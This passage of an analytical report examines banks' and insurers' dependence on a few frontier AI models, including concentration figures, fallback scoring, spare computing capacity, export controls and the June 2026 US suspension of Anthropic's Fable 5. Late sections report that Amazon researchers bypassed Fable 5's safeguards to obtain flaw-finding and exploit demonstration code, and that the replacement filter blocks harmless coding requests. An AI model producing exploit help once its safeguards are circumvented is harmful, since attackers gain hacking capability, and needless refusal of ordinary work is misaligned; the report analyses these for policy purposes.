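| Menlo, usage, mid-2025 | 2,131 | 2,300 | 4.3 to 4.7 |
| Menlo, API spending, 2025 | 2,770 | 2,914 | 3.4 to 3.6 |
| a16z, spending expected for 2026 | 3,457 | 3,578 | 2.8 to 2.9 |

Neither survey is ideal. Menlo asked 150 technical leaders at AI startups and large enterprises, and it is a major investor in Anthropic, as Dataconomy points out. The a16z survey covered 100 technology chiefs at very large companies. The surveys disagree about which developer leads, which matters for judging whose failure would do the most harm. But both sets of market shares put the market well above the American threshold for high concentration.

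The index can also stay about the same while the market changes a lot. In Menlo's figures for 2023, OpenAI had 50%, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%, which gives an index of at least 2,693. The index for 2025 is close to that, although OpenAI's share has roughly halved and Anthropic's has more than tripled. The other 31% of the 2023 market could raise that year's index as high as 3,654, so it is unclear whether concentration rose or fell. Customers evidently moved a lot of business between developers in two years, but this does not show how fast any of them could do it in an emergency.

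Payment records are newer than these surveys but do not fit the formula. In September 2026, 43.8% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. These are not market shares, because some businesses paid both. The percentages add up to 84.4%, but only 55.9% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.5% must have paid both developers. That is about half of the businesses that paid for AI. Many firms already have an account with a second supplier, even if they have never tried to move essential work to it.

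Concentration in UK finance looks lower when regulators count supplier relationships instead of spending. The three largest providers of model APIs account for 54% of the relationships that firms reported in 2026. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported a 44% share for the top three model providers. These shares give a small trial the same weight as a system that handles every customer complaint, so they could differ greatly from the providers' shares of important work.

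### Dependence through other suppliers

A bank can depend on a developer with which it has no contract. Suppose that banks buy AI software from ten companies, each with a tenth of the market. The Herfindahl index of market concentration is 10 × 10² = 1,000, which looks low. But suppose six of the companies build their products on one developer's model, three on a second developer's and one on a third's. Measured by the underlying model, the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the index is 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600. A bank that bought its coding and customer-service tools from different companies to reduce its risk could still lose both at once if they run on the same model and it becomes unavailable.

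Anthropic's accounts suggest that this kind of resale is large. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, according to Reuters, as cited by Freedom Bunker. The prospectus does not name them, but Freedom Bunker infers that they are Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, coding tools that together brought in about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $5 billion in annualised revenue at one point that year. A company that pays for Copilot would naturally list Microsoft as its supplier rather than Anthropic. Such tools often offer models from several developers, so some users could switch to another model if one developer withdrew.

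Resale distorts some measures more than others. Menlo's sample includes AI startups that build on other companies' models, so its shares already capture part of the indirect demand. A survey that asks banks to list their suppliers may miss this demand, so the UK figure of 54% could understate how much of the sector's AI runs on the three most common developers' models. Cloud companies also complicate the count, because a bank that buys Claude through Amazon might report Amazon, Anthropic or both.

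Individual firms cannot easily correct their sector's dependence on a few models. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) argues that when a whole sector builds on the same few models, it acquires a shared dependence that no single firm can see from its own position. In October 2026, the FCA advised firms to map their exposure to AI through outside suppliers as well as through their own use, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). Firms may find this hard, since 77% of respondents to the UK survey relied on deep technical understanding for systems they built themselves, but only 24% did so for third-party systems.

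### When heavy use becomes systemic

High use and high concentration do not by themselves make a developer systemically important. Many uses are optional, and most of the rest still have a person in charge who could do the work more slowly. Losing a tool may also not be very costly if it adds nothing measurable to profits. In a survey by the accounting firm PwC of more than 1,000 senior executives at US financial firms, 77% said that most of their AI investments were not producing measurable returns, as Cyprus Mail's *Financial firms face AI workforce gap as job cuts loom* (2026) reports.

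That inference holds only as long as the firm can go back to working without the tool. Suppose the European bank from earlier sections had 100 employees who each settled ten disputed payments a day, or 1,000 in total. With a model's help, 80 employees settle the same 1,000, and the bank lets the other 20 go. If the bank then loses the model, the remaining staff settle only 800 a day by hand, so the backlog grows by 200 a day and 3,000 customers are waiting after 15 working days.

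Suppose instead that 30 of the 80 joined after the model arrived and never learned to handle a dispute without it. If they manage only five a day by hand, the team settles 650 a day (50 × 10 + 30 × 5), and after 15 working days 5,250 customers are waiting. The bank used the model equally heavily and paid the same bill in both cases, so no survey of use or spending would show the difference.

Job cuts and lost skills are still mostly forecasts. Almost eight in ten of the financial leaders in PwC's survey expect their workforces to shrink by at least 20% within five years. In the Cambridge survey, only 24% of financial firms expect a net reduction in roles by 2030. PwC surveyed American executives, while Cambridge's worldwide sample included many small fintech companies, which may have few jobs to cut. The Cambridge report also lists among the risks of AI "collective forgetting", the loss of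 skills that a whole workforce no longer practises. Concern about this and about the loss of human oversight was more common in industry, especially at traditional institutions, than among regulators (60% against 42%). None of this evidence measures how well employees can still do the work without AI.

Unattended agents would deepen dependence in another way, because their work is harder to take over when they stop. Someone using a model to draft a reply knows what the customer wanted and can finish the job alone. But if an agent stops after working through hundreds of cases overnight, somebody has to find out which ones it completed. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's financial stability committee judged that a shift from AI that assists to AI that acts autonomously could add significantly to the risks. Only 2% of surveyed UK firms reported broadly autonomous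 agents in 2026, so that shift has barely begun in British finance. The case for calling any developer systemically important today therefore has to rest on particular essential functions, which the published figures do not identify.

### The missing register

No public dataset shows which AI models essential functions rely on. The EU's registers of technology contracts, and the UK reports due from 2027, will show which suppliers financial firms use, but a contract for complaint-handling software does not necessarily show whose model the software uses. Less information is often available outside Europe. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that only a fraction of financial regulators collect data on third-party AI dependence among the firms they supervise, and nearly half have no plans to start within two years.

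Firms themselves often don't know how much they depend on AI models. Shelby describes one team checking whether an AI system is accurate and fair while another plans for outages, and says the two rarely share a register. As a result, a firm may approve a model without recording which service would stop if the model became unavailable. Shelby recommends that firms classify each AI system by how critical it is and how easily they could replace it, and agree on a fallback in advance.

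For the invented bank's disputes team, a useful entry would contain roughly this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Essential function | Settling disputed payments |
| Software product | Case-handling system from an outside vendor |
| Underlying model | One named frontier model, reached through a cloud |
| Longest tolerable interruption | Two working days |
| Capacity without the model | 65% of normal volume |

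The bank could fill in most of this by checking its contracts and questioning the vendor. To learn the last figure, it would have to switch the model off for a day and count how many disputes the staff settle. If many banks did the same, a regulator could add up the entries for each model and estimate how many hours or transactions of essential work would stop if that model went offline.

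## How easily one model can replace another

The disputes team's capacity of 65% applies if the bank has no model. In practice, a bank that loses its model will first try another one. The result depends on how capable the fallback model is, how long the bank takes to move its work across, and whether the new supplier has enough computing power for all the customers arriving at once.

### How far the fallback trails

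The closest substitute for a closed frontier model is usually another closed frontier model. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, for example, is only four points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index. In June 2026, users who lost access to Fable 5 could also fall back on Opus 4.8, an older model from the same developer. Open-weight models are further behind, but they matter to customers who want a fallback that no supplier can withdraw.

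Raschka measured a 93-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December, up from 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so an estimate made soon after a release understates the typical lag. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Ergo was 175.

These figures are based on a general index that Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* describes as an item response theory estimate. Item response theory comes from exam marking and estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the candidates together. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on the index and Fable 5.2 scores 368. A bank that switched from one to the other would notice the 31-point difference, but the lag in days does not show how large that difference is.

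Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, averages over a longer period. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that model. The average gap was four months. Their rule favours open-weight models because it counts one as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of many random resamples of the test results. When they instead required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, which is closer to Raschka's rule, the average gap grew to six months.

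Most estimates of how far open-weight models lag in hacking, the ability that worried US officials in June, are longer than three months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. However, the US government's testers at CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less on cyber tasks, where it matched a February 2026 model, than overall, where it matched a December 2025 model.

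How easily one model can replace another may depend as much on the length of the task as on its subject. Vals, an AI testing company, had models try to break into simulated company networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives and a downloadable DeepSeek model met 73%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the model had to get from one company's network into another's. The OpenAI model met 27 of the 31 objectives in that scenario, and the DeepSeek model met 21.

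Public tests probably understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analysed 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to the public tests. A bank's own work is in effect a private test, so the longer lag may better reflect what the bank would experience. Epoch AI also notes that closed developers hold back some of their strongest models, so the measured lag understates the gap between laboratories. This makes no difference to customers, who could not have used those models anyway.

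Few customers can run the open-weight models with the shortest lag themselves. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla figures from September 2026 in which the best open-weight model trailed the closed leader by three index points, the best that fits on a single server by 10, and the best that fits on a single chip by 23. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it uses at least 64 specialised chips. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* found in late 2025 that some organisations cannot use Chinese models for compliance or branding reasons, so the relevant lag for them is Ergo's 177 days.

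An ability that the replacement model lacks doesn't matter for a job that doesn't need it. The analyst firm RedMonk, cited in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, thinks buyers should ask whether a model is good enough for practical use. Using the closed models of November 2025 as the benchmark, RedMonk judges that open-weight models became good enough between April and July 2026. This standard seems right for explaining a failed card payment to a customer, but it is less reassuring for finding security flaws, because an attacker may have the better model.

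### Moving the work

Switching to another model takes time, even if the two are equally capable. If a bank's programmers have tailored their prompts to one model, the same prompts may produce different results with another. Agents need more testing than chatbots because an agent that edits files or moves money can do damage before anyone notices a mistake.

Good tooling makes this part of switching easier. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini describe how their security company, Hacktron, prepared for the possibility that it would lose access to its model under export controls. They ran eight models in the company's own harness and counted how many of 15 known flaws in a small web application each one found. The open-weight models found slightly fewer than the best frontier models. Hacktron sells the harness and tested only one application, so the result may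 not hold elsewhere. But any firm can run the same kind of test on its own work to see how much performance it would lose by switching.

In a regulated firm, approving a replacement model can take longer than the programming needed to switch. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026), written from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, lists supplier checks, a security assessment, agreements on data handling, and access controls among the steps required before such an institution can test a model internally. A rule that customer data must stay in the EU would exclude a model that runs only in American data centres. If the old contract has a minimum spend, the firm may also pay two suppliers for a while. Running an open-weight model in-house avoids some of these negotiations, but it makes the firm responsible for infrastructure, security, updates and compliance, as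 Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* explains.

Insurance claims show how much the switching cost depends on how a firm uses a model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) describes two ways to extract information from an adjuster's notes on an injury claim, one of which uses a language model to read the notes and fill in fields such as injury type, treatment status and litigation stage. Another model can fill in the same fields if the insurer has defined them precisely. Otherwise, one model may record a complaint of pain as a confirmed diagnosis where another would not, and the insurer's estimate of the claim's cost will change with the model.

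In the second, the model turns the notes into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their meaning. Because a single number in the list may mean nothing by itself, the insurer fits a statistical model that relates the whole list to eventual payments. Blier-Wong notes that an insurer can keep this statistical model only if the old and new outputs have the same meaning and a compatible format, and embeddings from two different models generally don't. The insurer would have to create new embeddings for its past claims, refit the statistical model and test it. It can test on old claims whose final cost it already knows, since the final cost of new claims may not be known for years. An insurer that runs its own copy of an open-weight embedding model avoids most of this work.

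### Scoring a fallback in advance

Hudson proposes a measure of failover, the move to a fallback model when the preferred one is unavailable. The measure is the preferred model's score minus that of the best model from another provider on the same kind of work.

Hudson starts with 452 public benchmarks and sorts them by the kind of work they test, then groups the kinds of work into 38 areas of banking. The scoring method comes from chess. Each benchmark is a set of matches between pairs of models, and the model with the higher result wins. All models begin with a rating of 1,500. After a match between models $i$ and $j$ on benchmark $b$, the rating of model $i$ changes by

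$$\Delta R_i = 32\,w_b\,(S_i - E_i), \qquad E_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and $E_i$ is the result that the current ratings predict. The weight $w_b$ is between 0 and 1, and is high if the best models still get different results on the benchmark and many models, including recent ones, have taken it. A model rated 1,600 has an expected result of 0.64 against one rated 1,500. On a benchmark with a weight of 0.5, the higher-rated model gains about 6 points if it wins and loses about 10 if it loses. After running all the matches 20 times, Hudson rescales the ratings so that the average model has 50 points and 10 points equal one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings are spread.

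Suppose a bank uses the newest model from Alder. Alder and Birch are American developers, and Elm is a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The scores are invented.

| Model | Writing code | Checking documents against rules |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, newest | 74 | 70 |
| Alder, previous | 72 | 69 |
| Birch | 73 | 62 |
| Elm | 68 | 60 |

Switching to another provider lowers the score by 1 point for code (from 74 to 73) and by 8 points for documents (from 70 to 62). The bank's programmers have a good substitute but its compliance staff do not, and a single overall ranking would not show this difference.

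The method is cheap because it uses only published results, and a bank can apply it long before any cutoff. But the figure is imprecise. A model that wins a benchmark by a tenth of a point gets the same credit as one that wins by twenty points, so nobody can convert an 8-point gap into a number of extra mistakes. Public tests of compliance work are also scarce, so scores in that area depend heavily on tests of general reasoning. The measure covers only capability, not the time the bank needs to rewrite instructions, test the fallback or sign a contract, and Hudson leaves price and speed to future work.

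### Spare capacity

Suppose that customers of all providers need 100 units of computing, and a provider supplying 40 of them goes offline. The other providers supply 60 units with their machines 80% busy, so their full capacity is 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75 units. They can take on only 15 of the 40 displaced units. The remaining 25 go unserved, even if every customer switches instantly and all the models are equally good.

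In general, if the lost provider has a share $s$ of demand and the others run at utilisation $u$, the unserved fraction is

$$U = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{1-s}{u}\right)$$

All the displaced work fits only if $s$ is no larger than $1-u$, the idle fraction of the other providers' machines.

| Units the lost provider carried | Unserved if the others are 60% busy | 80% busy | 90% busy |
|---|---|---|---|
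| 20 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 40 | 0 | 25 | 33 |
| 60 | 33 | 50 | 56 |

At 80% utilisation, the market can fully absorb the loss of a provider with 20 units of capacity, but not one with 40. Market concentration therefore matters even when every customer has a second supplier ready.

The shortage can also affect customers who never used the lost model. If the remaining providers treat all requests alike, only three-quarters of requests get an answer, including those from existing customers. If the providers serve their existing customers first, the displaced customers get 15 of the 40 units they need. Software that automatically resends failed requests lengthens the queue, as does a fallback model that needs more computing for the same job. If the fallback needs a quarter more, the displaced demand rises from 40 units to 50, and 35 go unserved.

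The example assumes that the lost provider's chips sit idle, as they would after a power failure. But a legal order against one model leaves the chips working, and the developer can use them to run an older model. If the order covers all of a developer's models, a cloud company could eventually reassign the chips to a competitor.

Outages rarely show clearly whether users displaced from one model overload others, because overload and a shared fault look much alike from outside. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT failed for several hours, and Claude and the AI search service Perplexity had trouble the same morning. Displaced ChatGPT users may have overloaded the other two. But Perplexity also relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could have failed without any extra visitors. ChatGPT and Claude went down together again on 18 November 2025, this time because of a fault at Cloudflare, which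 carries web traffic for both.

### Shared models and shared clouds

A second vendor protects a customer only against faults that the two vendors do not share. Suppose an insurer can process claims with software from either of two vendors, each of which is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But if both products run on the same model, and its outages account for 0.8 percentage points of each vendor's downtime, the insurer has neither product for at least 70 hours a year.

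A shared model can also do harm while it is running. Blier-Wong warns that when insurers reuse the same models, they depend on shared predictions as well as shared providers. If a shared model failed to detect signs in the notes that injuries were getting worse, many insurers could at the same time set aside too little money for claims.

Clouds create a similar overlap. A bank that rents models from two developers through one cloud can still use one model if the other is withdrawn, but it loses both if the cloud fails. Renting one model through two clouds protects against the failure of one cloud but not the withdrawal of the model. Vendors that run their own copies of the same open-weight model are less exposed to both risks, though they still share the model's errors.

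### Losing one model, one developer or one country's models

If only Alder's newest model disappears, the bank in the example can switch to Alder's previous one, which is 2 points worse for code and 1 point worse for documents. The bank keeps its supplier, contract and data terms, and Alder's chips are still available. It mainly has to test the older model, which it may have been using a few months earlier.

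If all of Alder's models disappear, the loss for documents rises to 8 points and the bank has to approve a different supplier if it hasn't already. The bank also has to compete with Alder's other customers for other suppliers' capacity. In this case, the developer's size and the number of software vendors that built on its models both matter.

Losing every American model would be worse on all counts. The bank would have to use Elm's model, losing 6 points on code and 10 on documents. Capacity would be a bigger problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receive 88% of businesses' spending on model APIs, according to Menlo Ventures' 2025 figures. If they also did 88% of the computing, and the other providers were already using 80% of their capacity, 85 of every 100 units of computing demand would go unserved at first. Spending is only a rough guide to computing, however. Cloud companies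 outside the restriction could also move chips to open-weight models, and existing copies of American ones such as Ergo would keep working.

The same restriction in the other direction would do much less immediate damage. According to @IT, the White House suggested in July 2026 that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models. Those companies would still have the strongest closed models, but the best open-weight fallback they could legally use would change from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Ergo, which is about three months further behind.

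## How governments and developers restrict access, and the June 2026 suspension

Most restrictions apply to the export of a model's weights, the use of a hosted model, the chips that run it, or the choice of customers. An American ban on Chinese models would instead forbid companies to run software they may already have. What a customer loses depends on what the restriction controls.

| What the restriction controls | Example | What a European bank could still do |
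|---|---|---|
| Model weights | US rule of January 2025, never in force in practice; Chinese draft of October 2026 | Send requests to a copy in the developer's own country, if data rules allow |
| Use of a hosted model | US order of 12 June 2026 | Use other models |
| Computing power | US rule of 19 November 2026 | Carry on as before, unless its parent company is in China or another listed country |
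| Early access | Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Use the models on general sale |
| The customer's location or owners | Anthropic's 2025 ban on Chinese-owned companies | Carry on as before, unless its owners change |

### Model weights

A week before it left office, the Biden administration issued a rule to control the weights of closed AI models whose training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The rule exempted open-weight models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) dates it to 13 January 2025. The stated goal, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025), was to keep advanced models from malicious actors while responsible foreign users kept their access.

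Commerce never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it only in November 2026, as part of the new chip rule, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Such a rule does not restrict API use, but a bank that must keep customer data in the EU could still lose access to a model if the developer cannot get a licence to place a copy there.

China is considering a similar control. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The commerce ministry's draft, published on 16 October, is narrower than that report suggested. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list but exempt access through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip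 on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) gives a close reading of the draft. An exporter would need a licence for a model's weights, source code and other private technology if the model passes any one of three thresholds:

- at least 10²⁶ operations in training
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or volume of use

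No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the first threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four had reached the second, including Kimi K3. The ranking test could cover many more, because the ministry has not named the rankings it would use. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the size test as applying only to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security. If that is right, the draft is narrower than ChinaTalk's reading suggests.

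Under the draft, the developer of a new Chinese model above a threshold would need a licence before a foreign cloud company could host it. The control does not cover weights that are already public, so it would not affect a bank's saved copy of Kimi K3. The ministry promises automatic licences for new open-source work, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The ministry took comments until 15 November, but exporters have had to register covered transfers since the day the draft appeared. Registration has not ended open releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

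Beijing's reasons include fear of misuse, especially of AI that writes and alters malicious code by itself. ChinaTalk also sees an effort to protect Chinese companies' intellectual property. That would explain why the draft exempts online access, which earns those companies money without revealing how their models work.

### Computing power

The US chip rule of 19 November 2026 limits access to the machines used to train and run models. Chinese companies could not freely import the most advanced American chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send such chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo.

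The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, its measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, which works out to 16,000 units per chip.

Suppose a data centre in Norway rents 500 such chips to a Chinese company. The total is 8 million units, so no licence is needed. If the centre later rents the company another 300 chips at a linked site, the total reaches 12.8 million and the operator needs a licence, even if the chips have been in Norway for years. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the control can apply after the original export, when the use of the chips changes.

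The Chinese company could not easily get round the limit through a middleman. The rule also covers customers that train or supply models for companies in the listed countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the chip supplier knew of a violation. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

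The rule exempts systems that only rank or suggest products and content, such as an online shop's recommendations. It also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS thinks the risk of diversion there is high. Shipments to American-owned recipients don't need this licence if their suppliers file monthly reports. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the terms could still change.

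These measures burden Chinese developers, which need rented chips to train new models and serve customers abroad. They do not stop a European bank from using Claude or GPT.

### Developers' own choice of customers

Developers also refuse customers without a government order. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from China or other countries it does not serve, wherever those companies operate.

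Both developers also give only chosen partners access to their models that are best at hacking. Anthropic offered its first Mythos model to a handful of organisations under Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar group called Daybreak. The developers do this so that defenders can look for flaws in important software before attackers have an equally good tool.

A developer can usually check where a corporate customer is and who owns it when the two sign a contract. The US government's June 2026 request was much harder to meet because it called for checking the nationality of every employee who later queries the model.

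### From release to reinstatement

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale, while Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. (The first Mythos had gone to partners in April, and HSF Kramer mistakenly gives that date for Mythos 5.)

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

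What happened next is disputed. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic mentions no such request in its public statements. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both sides' accounts.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary. From then on it needed a licence to export either model or to give any foreign person access. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Commerce did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did four days later.

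The order exempted Americans and lawful permanent residents, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Both were offline by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order. Opus 4.8 and all other Claude models remained available throughout.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and for the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. The partners that regained access were US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when Commerce lifted the controls on both models.

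Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own apps and developer platform on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter. It promised customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds access "as quickly as possible".

Fable 5 went offline three days after it went on sale, and few customers are likely to have moved essential work to it by then. The episode is good evidence of how fast a government can remove a model, but it offers little evidence of what would happen if a bank lost a model it had used for a year.

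### The dispute over the bypass

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have blocked. They disagree about how dangerous that was.

The security case is based on the fact that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A bypass that completely removed Fable 5's safeguards would have given those abilities to anyone with an account. Sacks described the bypass that Amazon found as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Amazon also had little to gain from raising a false alarm because it has invested in Anthropic, though it develops competing models.

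Anthropic based its reply on its own tests of what the bypass produced. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. An attacker who wanted only this help could still have got it from Kimi K2.7 after 12 June, because Commerce had no means of withdrawing a Chinese model.

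These results deserve some caution, because Anthropic tested its own product and wanted it back on sale. In its 12 June statement, it described only a few minor flaws that were already known, and it disclosed the demonstration code later. However, it reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

The tests show that weaker models could match what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, but they can't show what a more determined attacker might have got with the same technique. Officials faced that uncertainty on 12 June. Waiting would have left a very capable hacking tool open to the public for days if the bypass turned out to be wide, but acting would have shut down a model no more dangerous than its competitors if the bypass turned out to be narrow.

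Anthropic stresses the difference between narrow bypasses, which unlock one specific behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. Testers had found no universal bypass of Fable 5 by the end of June. Anthropic argues that no developer can yet prevent every narrow bypass, so a government that withdrew a model for each one would stop nearly all new releases. This is a good argument against applying such a rule to all models. It is weaker against a rule for models with hacking abilities like those of Mythos 5, where even a small chance of a universal bypass matters more.

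Officials and Anthropic had no agreed test for deciding when a bypass justifies withdrawing a model. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores each bypass on four criteria:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do much more than with existing tools, including weaker models |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
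| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the result into an attack takes little human effort |
| Discoverability | Others can easily find or obtain the technique |

Amazon's bypass would score low for capability gain on Anthropic's account, while Sacks's description implies a high score. With a common scale, the two sides could at least have agreed on which other models to test and what result would count.

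Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Opus 4.8, an older model, answers the blocked requests. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so the bank's programmers would have regained access to Fable 5 in July, but Opus 4.8 would have handled some of their work. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about bypasses, and computing power for joint research.

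Suspicion about motives made the dispute harder to settle. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in a fight over how the military could use its models. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. A federal judge struck down the blacklisting on 27 August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). That ruling concerned a different department and legal power, so it does not establish whether Commerce acted in good faith.

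### Whether access is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without the public comment that usually precedes a new rule. According to Just Security, BIS had used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in an article on Mondaq (2026):

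- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Suppose a Canadian lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract. For the order to cover her, export law must control the model, the exchange must count as an export, and the cited grounds must extend to a lawyer in Canada, and each of these conditions is open to challenge.

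Commerce had previously treated weights and source code as technology, but never a whole model. Export control regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Commerce did not identify any item for which Fable 5 is required.

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The lawyer in Toronto receives only a summary, not technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a 2016 BIS rule distinguished potential access to technology from its actual release.

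Commerce's best reply may be that a developer can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. Enough answers can transfer some of the stronger model's ability, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of collecting them on a large scale. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation with recovering source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can do this with a lot of work, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, so it would be odd to treat a model's ordinary answers more strictly.

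Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer that helps someone build an attack tool might itself be controlled technology, even if the model is not. That theory fits the government's fear much better, but it covers only dangerous answers, not harmless ones such as contract summaries. To justify cutting off every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the two. The legal question then depends on the same disputed facts about the bypass.

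The military-intelligence provision applies to listed countries, which are unlikely to include Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

Some critics doubt that export controls can work on software at all. The R Street Institute argues that such controls depend on physical chokepoints, such as shipments that inspectors can track by serial number. This is a strong objection to controls on published weights, but it is less convincing for a hosted model, which runs on servers that the developer controls. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 within hours, although the government had no way to shut off access for foreigners alone.

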